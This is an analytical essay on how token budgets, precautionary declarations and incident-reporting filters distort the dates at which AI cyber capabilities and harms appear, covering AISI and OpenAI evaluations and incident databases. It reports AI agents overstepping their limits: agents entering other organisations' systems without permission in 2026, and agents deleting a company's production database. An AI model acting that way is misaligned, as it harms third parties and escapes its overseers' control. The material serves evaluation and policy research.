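A test's detection threshold also depends on *elicitation*, which means the prompting, tools, computing budget and extra training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. An AI agent's computing budget is usually the number of tokens it may process before testers stop the run. A run stopped at this limit is a censored result, because the agent might have succeeded with more tokens.

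The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied this with Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average. The agents also had a tool that summarised earlier work to save space, and AISI could not determine exactly how much the tools and the models each contributed.

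AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how a larger token budget can move the estimated onset of a capability earlier. One recent model had an 80% time horizon on cyber tasks of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. That sixfold rise equals 2.6 doublings. AISI had estimated from tests with the smaller budget that cyber horizons doubled every 4.7 months, so a tester who kept to that budget would expect to wait about a year for a four-hour horizon. Testing with the larger budget dates that horizon to the release of the existing model.

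A token limit can also determine whether a model solves a particular task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. Limited to 2.5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

A fixed token limit affects the longest tasks most, because the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. Testers therefore miss successes on the hardest tasks first, as in Bova's simulation. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low limit makes progress look too slow. AISI found that the trend among models from the past year was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. At that ratio, a doubling time of four months under the lower limit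 would be two and a half months under the higher one.

Larger token budgets do not always reveal more. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than published tests usually allow.

| Test | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
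| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Retesting old models on software repairs or medical advice in this way would hardly change any dates. The gain in mathematics is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems and the models differed widely.

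Feedback also affected how much a larger budget helped. In half of the runs, the testers told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Such feedback is realistic for breaking into a computer, because an attacker can often see whether an attack has worked, but less realistic for answering an exam question. Anyone dating a capability therefore needs to state the budget and the form of feedback as well as the level of success.

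### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

AISI built a test called The Last Ones, in which an agent attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, did not finish in any of its 10 attempts but averaged 16 steps.

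A record of full completions alone would show nothing until April, but the step count shows that an earlier model was already getting halfway. If every step were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, a model averaging 16 steps would finish about 22% of runs, and one averaging 22 steps would finish about 46%. These percentages are rough because some steps are probably much harder than others, but they suggest that full completion was close in February.

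The ten failures of Opus 4.6 do not contradict this, because its true success rate could have been as high as 26% by the exact form of the rule for a run of zeros. If the two models had been equally likely to finish, Mythos Preview would still have made all three completions about one time in ten. The first completion is therefore weak evidence that the ability began in April.

The evidence that older models lacked the capability is even weaker. AISI gave Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex only five runs each at the full budget, and a model that fails all five could still have a success rate of up to 45%. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o no more than 10 million tokens. No model had finished with a budget below 30 million, so those two were very unlikely to finish.

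More tokens would probably not have helped every older model. McFadyen and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5's progress levelled off before it reached the token limit, apparently because the model was not capable of going further. The step counts and the shape of the progress curve therefore help distinguish a model that ran out of tokens from one that could not do the task.

In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer version of Mythos Preview also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. This second result doesn't move the date of the capability back to the first version, because Anthropic had changed the model itself. The first version failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems, so AISI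 could not tell how well it would have handled the industrial part.

Neither simulation had people or software defending the network. The completions can be used to date the ability to attack small, weakly protected networks, but dating the ability to attack well-defended ones would require a different test.

### OpenAI's cyber levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, has two levels for cybersecurity. A model at the High level removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A model at the Critical level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and exploit them without human help.

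| Level | Last model judged below it | First model for which OpenAI could not rule it out | First firm finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | No separate announcement |
| Critical | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra, 7 August 2026 | Astra, 1 September 2026 |

OpenAI made the February designation as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the model was the first to pass all three of the company's tests for that level, but that passing them is "necessary but not sufficient".

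OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex to be below High, yet it and the newer model had similar results on at least two of the tests. They did equally well on a set of professional hacking puzzles. On a test of how consistently they exploited flaws in web applications, the newer model scored 90% and the older one 87%. The test had 34 challenges with three attempts each, so the difference was about three successes in 102 attempts, which chance alone could easily produce.

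A reader can mistake such a precaution for a finding. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Someone who built a timeline from that remark would date the capability's arrival to February.

OpenAI separated doubt from confirmation more clearly for the Critical level. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded 25 days later that Astra had reached that level.

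By then OpenAI had more evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI made a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra also did well on this test, using two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

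OpenAI needed most of the 25 days to gather this evidence, although it also continued some training. The crossing probably came between GPT-5.6 Sol and the version of Astra that OpenAI tested in early August. An analyst can record the crossing as an interval, as in Turnbull's method, instead of dating it to 1 September.

The interval for the High level is less clear. If the February precaution counts as a crossing, a model first reached the level between December and February. But that announcement did not establish that GPT-5.3-Codex had the capability, so a strict reading extends the interval to the first firm evidence. That evidence came no later than the September finding, because a Critical model is also above the High level. The December start is uncertain too, because tests can miss a capability that a model already has.

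These dates are also a poor guide to the speed of progress. High in February and Critical in September are seven months apart, but the first date marks a precaution and the second a finding. The dates on which OpenAI could not rule out each level are six months apart. The actual crossings could be closer together or further apart than either figure.

### Dating caution instead of capability

The case for precautionary declarations is that tests tend to detect a threshold crossing late and safeguards take time to put in place. When OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level in August, it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. If it had waited for the September finding, that work could have continued for another 25 days.

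Under the formula from the 2024 model, such protection means that the alarm usually goes off early. Suppose a tester with a sensitivity of 2 wants a 95% chance of an alarm by the time a system reaches level 5. The tester has to set the alarm at level 3.5, because 2 × 1.5 is 3 and e⁻³ is 5%. On average, that alarm goes off when the true level is 4, one level before the danger threshold.

The objection is that an early alarm reflects the developer's caution rather than when the capability appeared. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it said it expected models to reach High "in the near future" and was planning as though each new model could. With the same models, a slightly more cautious company might have declared High one release earlier, and a less cautious one might have waited. If developers became more cautious over time, dangerous capabilities would seem to arrive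 faster than they did.

A precautionary declaration records when a developer could no longer rule out a capability. This is a good reason not to use its date as a measurement of when a model reached that capability, but it doesn't weaken the case for early safeguards. To estimate when a model reached it, an analyst needs the scores, the budgets and the dates of failed tests. OpenAI's February document includes scores and numbers of attempts, so readers can apply a different cutoff, but the company's August announcement contains no scores.

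## What incident reports show about when AI harms began, 2020–2026

Developers choose when to test a model for a dangerous capability, but a real-world harm enters the public record only if someone reports it. The best-known record is the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020. It collects news reports of harms and near-harms from AI systems, and its editors combine reports about the same event into a single entry.

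### From a harm to an entry

If a fake video of a well-known doctor persuades a pensioner to buy a useless cream, the case has to pass six filters before it enters the database.

| Filter | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices that the seller has cheated the pensioner |
| Attribution | Someone realises that an AI system made the video |
| Recording | Someone writes the case down, for example in a complaint to the police |
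| Disclosure | The case becomes public, usually through the press |
| Capture | Someone finds the news report and submits it to the database |
| Scope | The case fits the database's definition of an incident |

Together, the filters make up the database's selection function. If each of the six filters lets through half the cases that reach it, one harm in 64 becomes an entry. If newspapers then begin to cover every recorded case, the number of entries doubles, although the number of fake videos has not changed.

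Disclosure depends mostly on journalists, because companies seldom report on themselves. The database has a place for official responses from the companies involved, but it holds very few, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Daniel Atherton, the database's editor, told Time that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of those. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) adds that news-based databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and widespread harms.

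A database's scope can affect its count more than any trend does. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor that also includes potential dangers, which it calls hazards. In September 2026 the monitor listed about 17,600 entries, roughly eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database. One entry was a warning by China's spy chief about AI and national security.

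Entries also differ in how many harms they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. Three of the 12 each summarised many cases, and the 12 together covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms. The number of entries grew sixfold, while the estimated number of harms grew at least 5,000-fold. Much of the increase in estimated harms probably reflects new statements about large groups of users, which the 2024 entries did not include.

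### Yearly counts and late additions

Surfshark (2023), a company that sells privacy software, counted fewer than ten incidents a year in the database from 2010 to 2014, and 91 in 2022. Wanyoike's *Number of reported AI incidents, 2012-2024* (2025) gives 233 for 2024, a figure from Stanford University's AI Index. The rise from 91 to 233 implies a doubling time of about 18 months. Neither count is final, because the editors keep adding incidents to past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

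The database's own roundups count entries by the date the editors added them. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covers the first period in the table, and further editions by Atherton cover the later ones.

| Period in which editors added the entries | New entries |
|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 |

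The total of 466 and the 2024 figure of 233 incidents count different things, although the first is exactly twice the second. An entry from 2026 can describe a much older event, such as a 2022 operation in which a surgical navigation system allegedly gave faulty guidance.

Incidents are often recorded months after they happen. Of the first 25 entries in the batch from February to April 2026, only eight describe events from February or later, and six describe events from before October 2025. Atherton explains that the editors had been searching south-eastern European news for cases they had missed. Scams were the batch's largest category, with 22 entries, but nine of those came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. Without those nine, scams would have ranked behind political misinformation, which had 16 entries.

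One of the Croatian entries concerns a fake video of the footballer Luka Modrić from 2023. Anyone who used the database in 2025 to date such scams in Croatia would have missed it. The new entries show that the scams began earlier than the database had previously indicated, but they don't establish when the first one occurred.

### More harm, more use or more attention

The number of recorded incidents is the product of how much people use AI, how often a given amount of use causes harm, and how likely a harm is to be recorded. Recorded incidents rose from 91 to 233 between 2022 and 2024, a factor of 2.56. If use doubled over that period and the chance of a harm being recorded rose by 28%, those two changes would explain the whole rise, without any increase in how often a given amount of use causes harm.

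*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, which suggests that use grew too. Spending is only a rough measure of use, but if use grew nearly as fast, recorded incidents per use may have fallen even as the total rose.

Atherton attributes part of the rise in incidents to closer press scrutiny of AI. The OECD's monitor shows that coverage of incidents has grown but has fallen as a share of all AI news. That share does not measure safety, because a large increase in articles about new products would lower it even if harms were becoming more frequent.

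The database can also attract attention to the harms it records. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a roundup in February 2026 called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian reported on the roundup under a headline that called it a study. Such coverage can prompt more people to look for deepfake fraud and submit cases.

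Incidents added to the database more recently have fewer reports each. The incidents in *From Incidents to Insights* averaged about 4.9 reports. By October 2025, Abraham and colleagues had about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, an increase of roughly 240 incidents but only about 560 reports, or 2.3 per additional incident. The database may have begun to include smaller events that interested fewer journalists, although recent incidents have also had less time to collect reports.

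A general rise in attention would increase reports of every category of harm by the same factor, so it would affect the mix of harms less than the total number of reports. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents, and the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. The repository's data also show that the share involving fraud and targeted manipulation grew from 2021 to 2025. These changes are too large and sustained to be chance, but journalists may have become particularly interested in deepfakes.

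New categories are harder to judge. Atherton noticed more cases in early 2026 of AI agents damaging the systems they were working on, for instance by deleting a company's production database. The batch contains seven such entries. If four were normal for a three-month period, chance would produce seven or more about one time in nine.

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate use from harm by estimating both in two periods. They call a harm "escalating" if harm per use is rising and use is not falling, and "mitigating" if use is rising but harm per use is not. They leave a harm unclassified when the evidence is too weak. Each comparison requires four estimates. If each is uncertain by a factor of 3 and the errors are independent, the change in harm per use is uncertain by a factor of 9, so an apparent tripling could be anything between a two-thirds fall and a 27-fold rise.

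Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to totals because a constant reporting bias cancels out of a trend. But if incidents become more likely to be recorded over time, the trend overstates the growth in harms, just as expanding testing in an epidemic makes infections appear to grow faster than they do.

### Counting only severe incidents

Laws usually require companies to report only severe incidents. Such a limit can turn a small change in severity into a large change in the count. Suppose that severities follow an exponential distribution with mean m, in which small harms are common and large ones increasingly rare. The share of incidents above a limit c is

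share recorded = e^(−c/m)

If the limit is five times the mean, the share of incidents recorded is e⁻⁵, or 0.67%. If the mean then rises by 20%, the share becomes e^(−5/1.2), or 1.55%. The number of recorded incidents therefore grows by a factor of 2.3, although the true number stays the same.

The result depends on how common extreme harms are. Under a *Pareto distribution*, the share of incidents above c falls only as a power of c, so very large harms are much less rare than under thinner-tailed distributions. With a tail index of 1.5, the share is proportional to c^(−1.5), and a 20% rise in all severities multiplies the number of incidents above c by 1.2^1.5, or about 1.3, whatever the value of c.

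| Limit, as a multiple of the original mean | Share recorded, exponential | Growth in count | Share recorded, Pareto | Growth in count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 1.2-fold | 19% | 1.3-fold |
| 5 | 0.67% | 2.3-fold | 1.7% | 1.3-fold |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 5.3-fold | 0.6% | 1.3-fold |

The change in severity barely shows in the recorded incidents. In the exponential case with a limit of five times the mean, their average severity rises only 3%, from 6 to 6.2 times the original mean. In the Pareto case, it doesn't change at all. An analyst would see many more incidents of about the usual severity and conclude that incidents had become more frequent.

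The worst of many incidents tends to be more severe than the worst of a few, even if the average incident has not changed. With the same Pareto distribution, ten times as many incidents make the typical worst case 4.6 times as severe. Trout and colleagues argue that the upper limit of severity appears to be rising, from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. They attribute this to AI agents' capability growing faster than their reliability, but an increase in the number of incidents could also produce such a rise.

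### What reporting laws would leave out

The EU AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" involving high-risk AI systems to national authorities. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report theirs to the EU's AI Office. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and certain violations of fundamental rights. Mengesha and colleagues object that it excludes many harms most people would consider serious. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

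California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, are narrower. They apply to a handful of developers and, according to Mengesha and colleagues, cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. California counts a harm as catastrophic if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

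Such a limit could make a harm appear to begin years late. In a hypothetical case where the number of deaths per fatal incident followed a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5, only about one fatal incident in 354 would kill 50 people or more. If fatal incidents also doubled every year, those killing 50 or more would reach any given yearly number about eight and a half years after fatal incidents in general did. A register that included only these larger incidents could remain empty for years while deaths rose.

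The severity scale also matters. Abraham and colleagues rated 75 self-driving incidents using an existing database field that reflects analysts' views of the impact on national security. None was rated "severe", though they included a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and a fatal Uber crash in 2018. A register that accepted only "severe" incidents would have excluded all 75.

Even complete official registers might not help outside researchers, because the EU law doesn't require authorities to combine or publish the reports, and neither American law requires public disclosure. A new reporting duty also makes incidents appear to begin when the duty does. If New York's register has no entries for 2026 and several for 2027, the law's start date would explain the difference.

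Abraham and colleagues recommend extending the EU reporting duty to all types of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest. Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary, anonymous system modelled on NASA's register of aviation problems, alongside compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. Near-misses and minor harms would give earlier evidence than catastrophes if the reporting rules stayed the same long enough to compare years.

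### Self-driving cars

News reports of AI incidents can rarely be checked against a compulsory record, but they can in California, where companies testing self-driving cars must report every collision within ten days and must report each year the total distance they drove. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the AI Incident Database's 75 self-driving incidents, which took place between July 2014 and February 2025 and were covered in 565 news reports.

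The average delay from incident to report was 170 days. The fitted delay distribution has a median of only about 17 days, so a few very long delays raise the average. The study's standard procedure also discards delays of more than five years, so the true average may be longer.

Monthly incidents and monthly collisions in the two records were only weakly correlated, at 0.12 on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Shifting the news-based series by two months raised the correlation only to 0.20, so a simple reporting delay does not explain the mismatch.

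Some mismatch is unavoidable because the database contains so few incidents. If California averaged 9 collisions a month with a standard deviation of 5, and the database recorded a random 7% of them, even this unbiased sample would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with the full record. The observed correlation of 0.12 is clearly lower, which suggests that journalists' choices also contribute to the mismatch. The database also covers incidents outside California and cars with human drivers, so the two records do not describe exactly the same events.

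Abraham and colleagues next assigned each month to one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", using each record separately. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would give 9.7%. A standard measure of agreement, *Cohen's kappa*, divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.06

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. But the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, and California had no month that fell into the corresponding phase. The records could therefore match in at most 39 months, and did so in 13. (The paper describes the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months.)

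The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions then fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but risk seemed to rise in the news-based record because the suspension brought more coverage.

The choice of date can reverse a trend. Abraham and colleagues found that self-driving incidents increased over time when counted by event date but decreased when counted by report date.

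They also divided incidents by distance driven for the four years with mileage data. The rate fell slightly while the raw count stayed flat, and they concluded that the incidents were due to more driving rather than greater danger. This is plausible, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), and the mileage covered only California while the incidents came from several places.

### Whether deepfake harm rose in 2022 or 2023

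Deepfakes are realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI. Nobody keeps a compulsory register of the harm they cause. The AI Incident Database contained 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They averaged fewer than one a month until the end of 2022, and 6.7 a month from January 2023 to January 2025.

Abraham and colleagues argue that the underlying change came earlier. They built a model that predicts each month's incidents from three things: the availability of deepfake software, the number of Google searches for "deepfake", and a smooth curve over time. They measured availability by the stars that users of GitHub, a website for sharing code, had given to eight programs. Each star lost half its weight every 24 months. The adjusted series is

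adjusted risk = ln(actual incidents / predicted incidents)

An algorithm then divided this series into periods with different averages, penalizing each extra division. It dated the lasting rise to March 2022, which Abraham and colleagues linked to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion.

The face-swapping programs Roop and FaceFusion cannot explain the break in the adjusted series. Roop first appeared on GitHub in May 2023, and FaceFusion followed later that year. The paper's appendix describes Roop as the tool behind "the 2023 viral explosion". The two releases fit the jump in raw counts much better.

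The date of the break also changes with the analyst's choices.

| Analysis | Start of the lasting rise |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, stars lose half their weight in 24 months | March 2022 |
| Repeat analysis, 24 months | September 2021 |
| Repeat analysis, 12 months | February 2022 |
| Repeat analysis, 6 months | February 2022 |
| Lower penalty, which allows five periods | January 2023 |

Abraham and colleagues describe their finding as robust. Every version shows low adjusted risk at first and higher risk later, but the starting dates differ by up to 16 months. The five-period version also weakens their claim that risk never returned to its old level. In its last period, from February to September 2025, adjusted risk was back near the historical average, even though the raw count had reached 13.2 a month, the highest in the data.

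Few incidents support any date in 2022. The database has ten incidents from October 2021 to December 2022, or about 0.7 a month. Before that, at least 70% of months had none. Zero has no logarithm, so the calculation needs a substitute value for months without incidents. If that value is fixed, the adjusted risk in those months can rise or fall only because the prediction has changed.

The adjustment for media attention may remove part of the harm itself. The model multiplies the predicted number of incidents by 1.88 for each standard deviation increase in searches, even though this estimate is very uncertain (95% interval about 0.85 to 4.2) and not statistically significant (p = 0.12). If a wave of deepfakes leads people to search for the word "deepfake", and searches rise by two standard deviations, the model predicts 3.5 times as many incidents, so a real tripling of harm would look like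 a fall in risk.

This problem would be worst in 2023 and 2024, when deepfakes were most in the news. Removing too much from those years makes the rise in 2023 look smaller and can move the apparent break towards 2022. But searches also prompt reports that nobody would otherwise have made, so leaving searches out of the model would also be wrong. Data on deepfakes that don't depend on press coverage, such as fraud claims at banks, would help separate the two effects.

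An analyst who wants to know whether each copy of a program has become more dangerous should divide the number of incidents by the number of copies. But if free software caused the harm to spread, dividing by its availability removes the increase that someone dating the harm wants to find. The smooth curve over time has the same effect, because a harm that grew exactly along that curve would never produce a break, however common it became.

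Late additions affect both dates. Abraham and colleagues estimated that 97.7% of deepfake incidents since 2021 had been reported within four months, and corrected the last four months of their series. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page defines reporting lag as the time from an incident to the publication of its first report, which excludes the time before an editor finds that report. At least seven fake advertisements from Croatia and Bulgaria in 2023 and 2024 entered the database only in 2026, after the study's data ended. Nowcasting from publication delays cannot correct for such late additions.

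The evidence supports a large rise in recorded deepfake harm in 2023, but it cannot show whether the underlying harm began to rise in 2022. The first harmful uses came even earlier, and news reports are a poor guide to them. Abraham and colleagues note that much early misuse took place on underground forums and received little coverage.

### Intrusions by AI agents in 2026

Several AI developers disclosed in 2026 that their agents had entered or attacked other organisations' computer systems without permission. The third column gives the latest date the developer could have found out, because only some exact discovery dates are public.

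| Developer and target | Event | Developer knew by | First public disclosure | Time from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 30 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Google | May | September | September | 3 to 5 months |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September | 10 September | 84 days |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July | 3 to 5 days |

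Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was the target of the July attack and disclosed it within days. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. For four days, the public record therefore included the attack but not its likely connection to OpenAI's agents.

The most recent of these events became public first. Someone who compiled a list on 20 July would have dated the first such intrusion to July. Ten days later, Anthropic's disclosure moved that date back to April. The disclosures in September added cases from May and June, so the number of known events from before July was still rising in September.

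The Hugging Face attack may have prompted other developers to search their records, which would explain this order. Anthropic's disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face's, and Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. But the dates alone do not establish the cause, because Anthropic might already have been investigating, or might have waited to finish its inquiry before publishing. Settling the question would require knowing when each developer began its search and what prompted it.

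These searches can find only what the developers' logs contain. If a company began keeping detailed records in April, it could find no earlier events, even if similar ones had happened. As with a failed test, the developer therefore needs to state how far back it searched and what it could have missed.

The AI Incident Database might not include all of these cases. Its stated scope is harm or near-harm from the "deployment" of AI systems, but the Anthropic and Hugging Face intrusions took place during tests. A strict editor could exclude them even though they affected real organisations. If editors later included them, the 2026 count would rise by several incidents at once.
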